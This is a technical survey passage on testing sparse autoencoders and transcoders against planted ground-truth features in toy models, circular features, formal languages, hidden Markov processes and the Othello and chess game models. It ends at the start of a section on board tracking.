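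Even if pairs describe the data well, they may be less useful. The first commenter pointed out that four diagonal directions still span everything, so nothing is lost. Anders replied that a language model might be less tidy. If a dictionary has separate latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C, it is unclear how to recover a feature for "the".

Anders and colleagues expect the problem to fade with larger sets. With $N$ colours and $N$ shapes there are $2N$ features but $N^2$ pairs, so each pair becomes rarer as $N$ grows. Whether the problem fades also depends on the dictionary's width. A dictionary with $2N$ latents can't give every pair its own latent once $N$ exceeds 2. A dictionary with $N^2$ latents can, and if the features are equally strong, representing pairs still gives a lower L1 penalty. Unlike absorption, the problem can occur without a hierarchy among the features.

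### Toy models that compute something

The models so far only store features and reproduce them. Shi and colleagues point out that preserving on-off inputs is a different task from computing a new feature, such as whether two inputs are both on. To study computation, researchers often use a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reads a layer's input and predicts its output. Recovery then means that the transcoder's latents carry out the same steps as the layer.

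Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes absolute values as $|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. On random sparse inputs, the transcoders correctly learned these two parts for each $x_i$. Olah then made 5% of the data a single fixed input vector, with a 1 in its first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fired on this vector and produced the whole answer. This lowered the sparsity penalty by replacing three active latents with one, but the layer itself does not treat that vector specially.

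The transcoder's outputs match the real layer's, but they respond differently to changes in the input. Raising the first input changes only the first output in the real layer, but it changes the first three through the extra latent. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, the tables of how much each output responds to each input. This removed the extra latent, although the latents for the three inputs involved remained slightly off. Olah presents the note as very preliminary and warns that a layer in superposition has small interference terms in its Jacobian that a transcoder should not copy.

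*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a two-layer toy model with weights set by hand. The model computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer checks these two conditions, and the second combines the results. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents that read the first layer's input can also write directly to the second layer's output. The trained transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly with eight active latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight detected the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and the others detected when one of the conditions failed. The transcoder therefore acted as a lookup table, whereas the original model fails if the link between its layers is cut.

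The loss encourages this shortcut because an active latent can write to another layer with little added penalty. In the version tested, the penalty depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so two vectors of length one contribute 1.41 instead of 2. A commenter objected that a wrong circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than true and false. That test would be useful because the training data contained all 16 combinations of true and false, and a lookup table would get them all right.

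*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) moved the test to a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can fire at a time. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, and recovery means finding the vectors of all 8,192 neurons. In the middle layer, a transcoder reached an MMCS of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder and about 0.24 for random directions. The transcoder had an advantage because its equations have nearly the same form as the layer's, with the same width and the same limit of eight active units. The autoencoder received only the output and had to infer which eight vectors had produced it.

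These neurons are also more natural units than those of a conventional model. Descriptions written by a language model predicted their firing with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a conventional model with the same loss. This supports using them as ground truth, but doesn't establish that each neuron corresponds to exactly one feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* uses a small transformer that copies two symbols in order and represents the order by the relative strength of their features. Some latents tracked the order through their activation values, which a score based only on whether latents fire would miss.

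Trained toy models that compute more functions than they have neurons have been scarce. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes one that represents each input feature with a small set of neurons. When the researchers replaced the learned sets with ones they had designed, the loss rose by only 10% to 20%. This gives dictionary tests a fairly precise ground truth for a network that learned its computation through training.

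### Limits of small models

Elhage and colleagues call their geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and think it may be partly peculiar to the toy model. A feature in a pentagon has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, and features in separate groups do not overlap. Random directions in 768 dimensions all overlap with each other, but typically with a cosine of only about 0.04. A dictionary for a small toy model therefore has to separate a few features that interfere strongly, while in a wide layer the difficulty may come from many weak overlaps.

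Two-dimensional models are easy to draw, but Elhage and colleagues found them much harder to optimise than three-dimensional ones, and had to fit each model several times and keep the best. The autoencoders in the composed-features experiment also worked in two dimensions, with only four latents. Repeating the experiment with more colours and shapes in a wider layer, at several dictionary widths, would separate the effect of the L1 penalty from the difficulty of training in two dimensions.

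## Testing dictionaries on circular and multidimensional features

Each planted feature so far had a single direction, but some properties seem to need more. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle in a plane of activation space. Describing a day's position on that circle takes two dimensions. Sparse dictionaries learn single directions, so researchers plant circles and other shapes to test how dictionaries represent them.

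### Features that cannot be split

Any two features can share a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a plane holds one feature or two. They call a feature reducible if rotating its coordinates can split it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. Rotation cannot split points spread evenly around a circle in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and the points do not bunch along a line.

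Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so two scores measure how close they come. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

### Planting shapes

An experimenter can plant such a feature by multiplying an on-off gate by a point on a shape:

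$$x = \sum_i g_i\, r_i\, m_i(\theta_i)\,V_i + \varepsilon$$

The gate $g_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, $r_i$ is its strength, and $\theta_i$ is the position on the shape. The rows of $V_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that place the shape in activation space, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For a circle, $m_i(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. If $m_i$ is the constant 1, the feature has one direction, as before.

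Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, planted 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with four present in each sample. The shapes are of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments), with six variants of each, all scaled to the same average size. A shape can occupy more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For example, a circle occupies two dimensions, but a single angle locates any point on it.

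By this count the 48 shapes occupy 126 dimensions, which is fewer than 128. They are therefore not in superposition by the paper's definition, and a linear map could separate them exactly. A harder version would need more shapes or fewer dimensions.

### How latents tile a circle

Suppose a dictionary has $n$ directions spaced evenly around a planted circle of radius 1, and a TopK encoder lets one latent fire at a time. The closest latent fires. If it is off by an angle $\varphi$, the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$, which averages

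$$\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

Doubling the number of latents therefore cuts the error to about a quarter.

An L1 autoencoder, by contrast, can reconstruct the circle exactly with four latents, one along each half of the two axes. More latents can't reduce the error, but they can reduce the L1 penalty, because a point between two nearby directions needs less total activation than a point between two perpendicular ones. If $n$ latents are evenly spaced and the two nearest reconstruct each point exactly, the total activation averages $(n/\pi)\tan(\pi/n)$.

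| Latents on the circle | Squared error with one latent active | Total activation for exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 1.0003 |

Tiling can thus reduce the penalty by at most about a fifth. (With more than four latents, a ReLU encoder only approximates the values in the last column.) This is consistent with the experiments in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). The L1 autoencoders spread their latents around the circle, and each latent fired on its own arc. The total loss fell slightly with each increase in width and levelled off after a few dozen latents.

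Engels and colleagues found that when the dictionary had only two latents, both fired on every point, and the decoder bias shifted the reconstruction back to the centre. This works for a circle that is always present. If the circle were sometimes absent, the latents would also have to fire in its absence to cancel the bias.

Each tiling latent represents only one arc of the circle, so no single latent is the whole feature. The position of the arcs is arbitrary, because rotating all the directions together leaves the loss unchanged. Two training runs can therefore learn different latents and describe the circle equally well.

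When Michaud and colleagues instead varied the feature's strength, sampling the radius between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. The encoder's bias probably explains this. A ReLU latent needs a negative bias to fire on less than half of the circle, and no fixed bias suits every radius, while the four-latent solution needs no bias and is exact at all of them. A TopK encoder chooses latents by rank, which doesn't depend on the radius, so it might keep tiling the circle, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU encoders.

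### Can a few shapes use up a wide dictionary?

If tiling keeps lowering the loss, training might assign most of a wide dictionary to a few common shapes and leave rare features without latents. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that features lie in perpendicular subspaces. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

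$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

For one-direction features, the first latent brings the whole gain, so the $N$ latents go to the $N$ most common features. For shapes, they assume that the loss falls gradually, as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, and that frequencies follow $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best allocation one more latent is worth the same everywhere, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

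If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common feature keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of features with any latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the most common feature takes up about a third of all latents, and a dictionary ten times wider has latents for only five times as many features. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with any latent grows in proportion to $N$.

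One shape is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a shape and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

It is not yet known whether real dictionaries are in this regime, and there is little evidence on each exponent. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. When they varied the radius, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off early. This amounts to a very large $\beta$, for which the problem does not arise. Engels and colleagues also found an intensity direction in GPT-2's weekday feature that makes it more like a cone than a circle.

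To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues looked at how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Sorted by rank, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values imply a negative $\alpha$, and the harmless case would follow for any $\beta$. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies. A more speculative estimate of $\alpha$, based on the scaling laws of language models, is between 0.07 and 0.34.

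They also looked for tiling directly by checking whether latents had close neighbours, as latents packed onto one shape should. In some Gemma Scope autoencoders, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. An autoencoder for the vision model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates. The check would detect a circle tiled by about 26 or more latents, since neighbours would then have a cosine of at least 0.97. It could miss the spheres that cause the most trouble in the model, because among 10,000 random directions in seven dimensions, the nearest neighbour typically has a cosine of only about 0.96.

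### The geometry each architecture assumes

The encoder also limits which shapes a latent can single out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit using a latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which it fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. TopK keeps only the most strongly activated latents, so each one fires within a range of angles. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same dimension.

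They tested both limits on Gaussian clusters, with one cluster per concept. The first dataset is two-dimensional, with clusters at different distances from the origin. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the others, but not an inner one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK was mediocre on both.

The second dataset has five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters occupy 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and have similar total variance. The TopK autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no single $k$ suited all five. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for the larger clusters.

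Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder) to handle both cases. Each latent has a prototype, a point $w_i$ in activation space, and the code depends on distances to the prototypes:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \lVert x - w_i\rVert^2$$

Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to its input, and usually sets most of them to zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.5, the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and outer clusters, and at one setting the number of active latents nearly equalled each cluster's dimension.

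These data suit SpaDE because every sample belongs to exactly one cluster. Superposition is harder for SpaDE because its prototypes have to cover combinations of features. If two circles are present at once and each needs 24 positions, there are 576 combinations to cover, whereas a dictionary of directions can cover both circles with 48 latents. Bhalla and colleagues, who include two of SpaDE's designers, prove that if two shapes lie in perpendicular subspaces and stay away from zero, prototypes that cover their sums can't also lie close to the separate shapes. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, their SpaDE dictionary explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for five ordinary designs.

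### Scoring a group of latents

One-to-one matching fails when latents tile a shape. For example, 24 latents that each fire on a different 15-degree arc of a circle together reconstruct it with an error of 0.6%, but as a detector of the whole feature, each has a recall of 1/24 and an F1 of 0.08. Matching by direction is no better. If the experimenter uses two perpendicular axes as the planted directions, two latents match them with almost perfect cosines and the other 22 are left unmatched. Rotating the axes selects a different pair, even though the data are the same.

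The score therefore has to apply to a group of latents. Engels and colleagues form groups by clustering decoder directions with high cosine similarity, then reconstruct the activations from one group at a time. In a test with two planted circles in perpendicular planes, one present per sample, this method recovered both circles almost exactly. On GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by the two irreducibility scores. The clusters for weekdays, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

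Clustering latents by cosine similarity works if they tile the shape finely, but it would split up the four-latent solution, whose directions are perpendicular or opposite. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by whether they fire together. They fit an Ising model, a statistical model of on-off variables that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or apart after accounting for all the others. In Llama, this method separated the latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures into three groups and cosine similarity did not, although the comparison used only three latents per concept.

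Once there is a group, several scores are possible:

- Principal angles compare the subspace that the group spans with the planted one. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^{\top}V$ are the cosines of the angles, and all of them equal 1 for a perfect match. The group's size needs a limit, since enough latents span everything.
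- Restricted $R^2$, from Bhalla and colleagues, measures how much of a feature's true contribution a few chosen latents reconstruct. They expect as many latents as the shape has dimensions. But two perpendicular latents with positive activations reach only a quarter of a circle and explain half its variance, so testers should also report the score for twice as many.
- Decoding predicts the planted position, for example by fitting $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ to the group's activations. Using the whole dictionary would prove little, because any good reconstruction preserves the position.
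- Support size counts the latents that fire for a feature. Bhalla and colleagues count only those that fire on at least 10% of its samples, which would miss all 24 latents in the example above.

In their benchmark, restricted $R^2$ was highest for TopK autoencoders with $k$ near 4. With larger $k$, many redundant latents fired for each shape, which they call dilution. A best $k$ of 4 is surprisingly low, since four shapes occupy 10.5 dimensions on average. The groups from the Ising model were clearest at a $k$ of about 8 to 16, which fits 10.5 better. On Llama, explained variance kept rising well beyond each shape's number of dimensions, so they conclude that ordinary dictionaries dilute real features too.

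### Dictionaries made of blocks

Several research teams in 2026 built the grouping of latents into the dictionary. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version with small blocks of latents, where the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norm. All latents in a block can be active at once and can take negative values, so two latents can represent a whole circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that lets each block shrink to the dimension of its feature.

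*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compared block dictionaries with a TopK autoencoder on planted mixtures of single directions, circles, spheres and tori. The TopK autoencoder reached an $R^2$ of about 0.53 for the separate features, while the block dictionaries came close to the best achievable score. The data follow exactly the model that block dictionaries assume, so the result supports them only to the extent that real features have this form.

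### Whether a weekday is really a circle

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that apparent shapes can come from one-direction features that fire in correlated ways. It finds geometric structure in the activations of twelve month-related latents from an autoencoder for Google's Gemini, without using the latents' directions. However, latents that tile a real circle would also fire in calendar order, so this evidence fits both views.

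Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays on a model's weekday circle represent anything. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as far as times of day did. Engels and colleagues had taken similar shifts in Mistral as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

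An experimenter who wants to imitate weekdays should plant seven points on a circle, not a continuous ring. Seven latents can then reconstruct the feature exactly, with one active at a time, and one-to-one matching works again if each day counts as a planted feature.

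## Testing dictionaries on formal languages and hidden Markov processes

An experimenter who trains a transformer on an artificial language knows the variables underlying every string but has to find out whether and how the network encodes them. The advantage of this setup is that the network learns its features by predicting the next symbol, as a language model does.

### Three grammars and the latents that matched them

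Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three languages:

- Dyck-2 contains all strings of two kinds of brackets in which every bracket has a partner. A network has to keep track of the brackets that are still open.
- Expr contains arithmetic expressions that put each operator before its operands. A counter of missing expressions starts at 1. An operator with $n$ operands adds $n-1$, and a digit subtracts 1. For a two-operand operator, a one-operand operator, 3 and 7, the counter reads 2, 2, 1 and 0, and at 0 the expression is complete.
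- English is a toy grammar of subject-verb-object sentences, with ten words for each of six parts of speech.

The transformers had two blocks and 128 dimensions, and over 99% of the strings they generated were valid. Menon and colleagues trained L1 and TopK autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first block. They then inspected latents by hand, guessed what each one represented and computed the correlation between each guess and the latent's activations.

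| Language | Variable | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| English | Adverb | 0.999 |
| English | Adjective | 0.985 |
| English | Verb | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunction | 0.932 |
| Dyck-2 | At least 11 open brackets | 0.924 |

The Expr result is the most impressive because the counter depends on the whole string so far. A word's part of speech depends only on the word itself, so a latent can match it without the network having computed anything. In Dyck-2, the reported latents pick out ranges of depth, and none tracks the depth itself.

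Every latent in the table except the Expr one comes from an autoencoder in which up to 128 of 1,024 latents could fire at once. The activation has only 128 dimensions, so the sparsity limit hardly constrained the autoencoder.

Hindupur and colleagues trained several dictionary designs on a transformer that had learned the same English grammar. The parts of speech formed separate clusters in activation space. In every design except their own, SpaDE, some latents fired together across different parts of speech.

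### Sensitivity to training settings

To test reconstruction, Menon and colleagues replaced the first block's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the percentage of generated strings that were still valid. With no normalisation, the TopK autoencoders averaged 49% on Dyck-2, 99.9% on Expr and 92% on English. When the researchers normalised both inputs and reconstructions, the averages fell below 0.4% in all three languages. No L1 variant averaged more than 33% in any language.

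In every language, the two best variants were TopK with no normalisation and TopK with only the inputs normalised. This is a clear trend, although the paper reports none. The averages pool all widths and penalties, so a few L1 settings may have worked well despite a poor average. In the 2022 Conjecture tests, L1 autoencoders recovered the planted features only within a limited band of penalties. One L1 autoencoder here had a latent for the last symbol of an Expr string, with a correlation of 0.984.

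### Latents that correlate with a variable but do nothing

The grammar predicts how a latent should affect the network's output as well as when it should fire. In the English grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, so raising the adjective latent should produce more nouns. Menon and colleagues had the network generate text with this latent held at each of 11 values, from minus its maximum to plus its maximum, at every word. The mix of parts of speech hardly changed.

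The Expr latent had no effect either. If the network used it to decide when to stop, setting it high should make the network write exactly one more expression. But the network wrote eight expressions at every setting when the prompt needed eight more, and it wrote one when the prompt needed only one.

At least three explanations fit these results:

- Other latents may carry the same information, so that changing one leaves the rest intact. This is plausible with so many latents active.
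- The latent's decoder direction may miss the part of the activation that the second block reads, even though its encoder detects the variable well.
- The second block may not use the variable in this form at all. It could recompute the counter from the earlier symbols through attention.

The first two are faults of the dictionary, but the third is not. Making the same change along a direction found by a supervised probe would help distinguish them. If that also had no effect, the problem would not be in the dictionary. Menon and colleagues report no such comparison, so although their result establishes that correlation is not enough, it does not show what went wrong.

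### A training term for causal latents

Menon and colleagues proposed adding a term to the loss that rewards latents for having a predictable effect on the output. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the latent activations for two symbols in the same string, and let $g$ stand for everything after the encoder, up to the network's output scores. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \big\lVert\, g\big(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2\big) - \big(\lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

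with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. It is small if blending the two sets of activations also blends the two outputs. For each symbol, the method picks the partner with the most similar latent activations.

With this term, autoencoders on the English model had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that affected the output as the grammar predicts. Raising the adjective latents produced more nouns, and raising the verb latents produced fewer verbs. However, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply once the mix of words changed noticeably.

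The term also favours some variables over others. It is zero when $g$ is linear, so it rewards latents that act through the nearly linear parts of the network. When Menon and colleagues traced the effect of an adjective latent, almost all of it passed through the second block's MLP and almost none through its attention. Only adjectives, verbs and adverbs determine by themselves what may come next. After a noun, the options depend on whether it is a subject or an object, which the network can identify only by attending to earlier words.

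On Dyck-2 and Expr, where generation relies on such memory, the term produced no interpretable latents. A tester who used it could therefore wrongly conclude that a network has no counter when the counter acts through attention.

### One belief update by hand

In a hidden Markov process, a predictor sees only the symbols, so it can't know the hidden state for certain. The best it can do is keep a probability for each state. Together, these probabilities are called its belief.

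The usual example is Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. In a common version, which *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.90 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

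Before any symbol, each state has probability 1/3. If the first symbol is A, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.075 each. Suppose the next symbol is B:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After the possible move | 0.7725 | 0.11375 | 0.11375 |
| Times the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divided by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

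For example, 0.7725 is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15. Order matters because seeing B and then A would swap the first two probabilities.

In matrix form, let $\eta$ be the row of current probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ hold the chance of moving from each state to each other state while emitting symbol $x$. The new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total in the last row of the table.

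### The belief triangle in the network

Three probabilities that add up to 1 have two degrees of freedom, so every belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Over all possible strings, the beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal of smaller and smaller triangles.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and computed the exact belief for every input. They fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the three probabilities that make up the belief. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A separate check held out 80% of inputs from the fit, and the fractal appeared on those inputs too. The pattern sharpened gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs across inputs, the fitted map sent every activation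 to the centre of the triangle.

The belief can also be spread across layers. In another process, every third bit encodes whether the two random bits before it differ. No single layer of the network trained on this process represented the beliefs linearly, but the concatenated activations of all layers did. We therefore shouldn't expect a dictionary trained on one layer to recover them.

Even for Mess3, the right target depends on the layer. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found a different fractal between the attention step and the MLP. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with a weight that shrinks with distance, instead of multiplying and rescaling probabilities one step at a time. With the probabilities above, their simplest equation gives 0.51, 0.63 and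 −0.14 for the string AB, a point outside the triangle. The MLP then maps such points close to the true beliefs. The true beliefs are therefore the wrong target for scoring a dictionary of the attention output.

### What a sparse dictionary should find

The obvious dictionary for Mess3 has one latent per hidden state. Each latent points from the centre of the triangle to a corner, and its activation equals the probability of its state. No probability in Mess3 is ever zero, so all three latents would fire on every input.

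A sparsity penalty favours strengths that differ from the probabilities. The three corner directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so subtracting the smallest probability from all three doesn't change the reconstruction. For the string AB, strengths of 0.303, 0.541 and 0 reconstruct the belief exactly. This uses two latents instead of three and reduces the L1 penalty from 1 to 0.84.

An ordinary encoder can't compute that subtraction exactly. Reading along the three directions gives 0.03, 0.39 and 0. As with circles, four latents along two perpendicular axes avoid this problem, and a wider dictionary may tile the shape. No latent has to point at a corner in either case.

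Latents that don't match hidden states one-to-one therefore don't indicate failure here. The score should again apply to a group of latents and measure how well their combined contribution predicts the belief. Scoring latents as detectors of the actual hidden state would also be unfair because even a perfect observer often guesses the state wrong.

### Dictionaries trained on belief geometry

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a small transformer on five independent processes at once. Three were Mess3 processes with different settings, whose belief states lie in a triangle. The other two had belief states that lie in a disk. Each of the 432 possible symbols encoded the outputs of all five processes.

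In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on the same kind of mixture. A joint belief about all five processes would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each. The trained networks used about ten dimensions and kept the five beliefs in perpendicular subspaces. A dictionary can therefore be tested on whether it finds five groups of latents that each span one plane.

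Levinson trained TopK autoencoders with 256 latents and grouped the decoder directions by the low-dimensional subspaces they span. In the best setting, with $k=12$ and six groups, each process had its own group and the sixth was noise. The groups' contributions predicted the beliefs with an average $R^2$ of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89 across the processes.

This recovery is partial, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the dictionary. The transformer predicted only 7% of symbols correctly on a deliberately noisy task, so its internal belief states may have been imprecise. An $R^2$ computed from the raw activations would give the ceiling for the dictionary's score.

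Individual latents fired in regions of a triangle. In the group with the highest $R^2$, one latent fired near one corner and another fired near the other two. The first latent fired near one corner in all three triangles, so it was not specific to the process its group matched.

Levinson then searched for triangles in Google's Gemma-2-9B, where no beliefs are known. A group of latents can look like a triangle just because each latent covers a different context, so he tested whether the position in the triangle predicts the next word better than the best single latent does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three random groups did. A group that combines several unrelated distinctions could also pass, and Levinson acknowledges that one of the five may have done so for this reason.

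### Establishing the ground truth first

Before blaming a dictionary for missing a variable, a tester should check that the network predicts about as well as the best possible predictor, which researchers can compute exactly for a hidden Markov process. Linear probes can then locate the variable, but the tester needs to compare a successful probe's result with a baseline.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on processes with four hidden states and varied how much each symbol reveals about the state. In the clearest case, a probe recovered the beliefs about the state with an $R^2$ of 0.93. But a probe on an untrained network of the same design did about as well, and so did a probe given only the last four symbols. The trained networks predicted almost perfectly, so they may well have used beliefs, but the probe results are not evidence that they did.

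Interventions gave better evidence. X grouped the activations into four clusters and replaced one activation with another from a different string. In the clearest case, the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions (zero if they are identical) was 0.009 when the replacement came from the same cluster and 0.236 when it came from a different one. When the symbols revealed little about the state, the divergences were 0.001 and 0.003.

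X also found that an autoencoder did not help recover the transitions between hidden states. This result is weak evidence about autoencoders in general, because this one was trained for only two passes over about 19,000 activations.

A more direct test is to replace the belief itself. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the output of two simulated agents that react to each other. They overwrote the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different string, then compared the output with what Bayes' rule predicts for the new combination. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited output and that prediction. Some of the processes they tried could not be steered this way, so the test has to be repeated for each new testbed.

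With these checks done, the tester can say more about where a failure lies:

| Probe | Editing what the probe reads | Latents | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in every layer | Not possible | None match | The network lacks the variable or encodes it nonlinearly or across layers |
| No better than on an untrained network | No effect | Some match | The latents may only reflect the recent symbols |
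| Better than on an untrained network | No effect | Some match but have no effect | The network probably does not use the variable in this form |
| Better than on an untrained network | Predicted effect | None match, or they have no effect | The dictionary is at fault |

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Artificial languages are much simpler than natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) narrows this gap by using a language model, Gemma-2-2B, to generate 400,000 short documents while shifting its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the hidden process kept its current direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on the documents. Because the hidden process and Gemma's word probabilities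 are known, the exact beliefs about the hidden state can still be computed.

A linear readout of the small model's activations predicted these beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the current direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. A second model, trained on documents in which the process jumped to any of the other directions at random, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test. The readout's accuracy therefore depended mostly on detecting the eight influences in the text and only a little on having learned the ring.

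Training a dictionary on the small model would be a natural next test. The dictionary would have to find one weak variable with known values among all the unknown features the model needs for ordinary text.

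## Testing dictionaries on Othello and chess models

A board position has far more known properties than the grammars and hidden processes of the last section. Two tests from 2024 used networks trained on game moves, and their results seem to conflict. Huben found that an autoencoder had good detectors for only 9 of 180 properties of an Othello board, but Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed Othello positions from an autoencoder's latents with an F1 of 0.95.

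### Models that learn from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 512 dimensions, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of the squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second model trained on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

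The chess model that Karvonen and colleagues used has the same architecture. It learned from 16 million human games written as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

### Evidence that the models track the board

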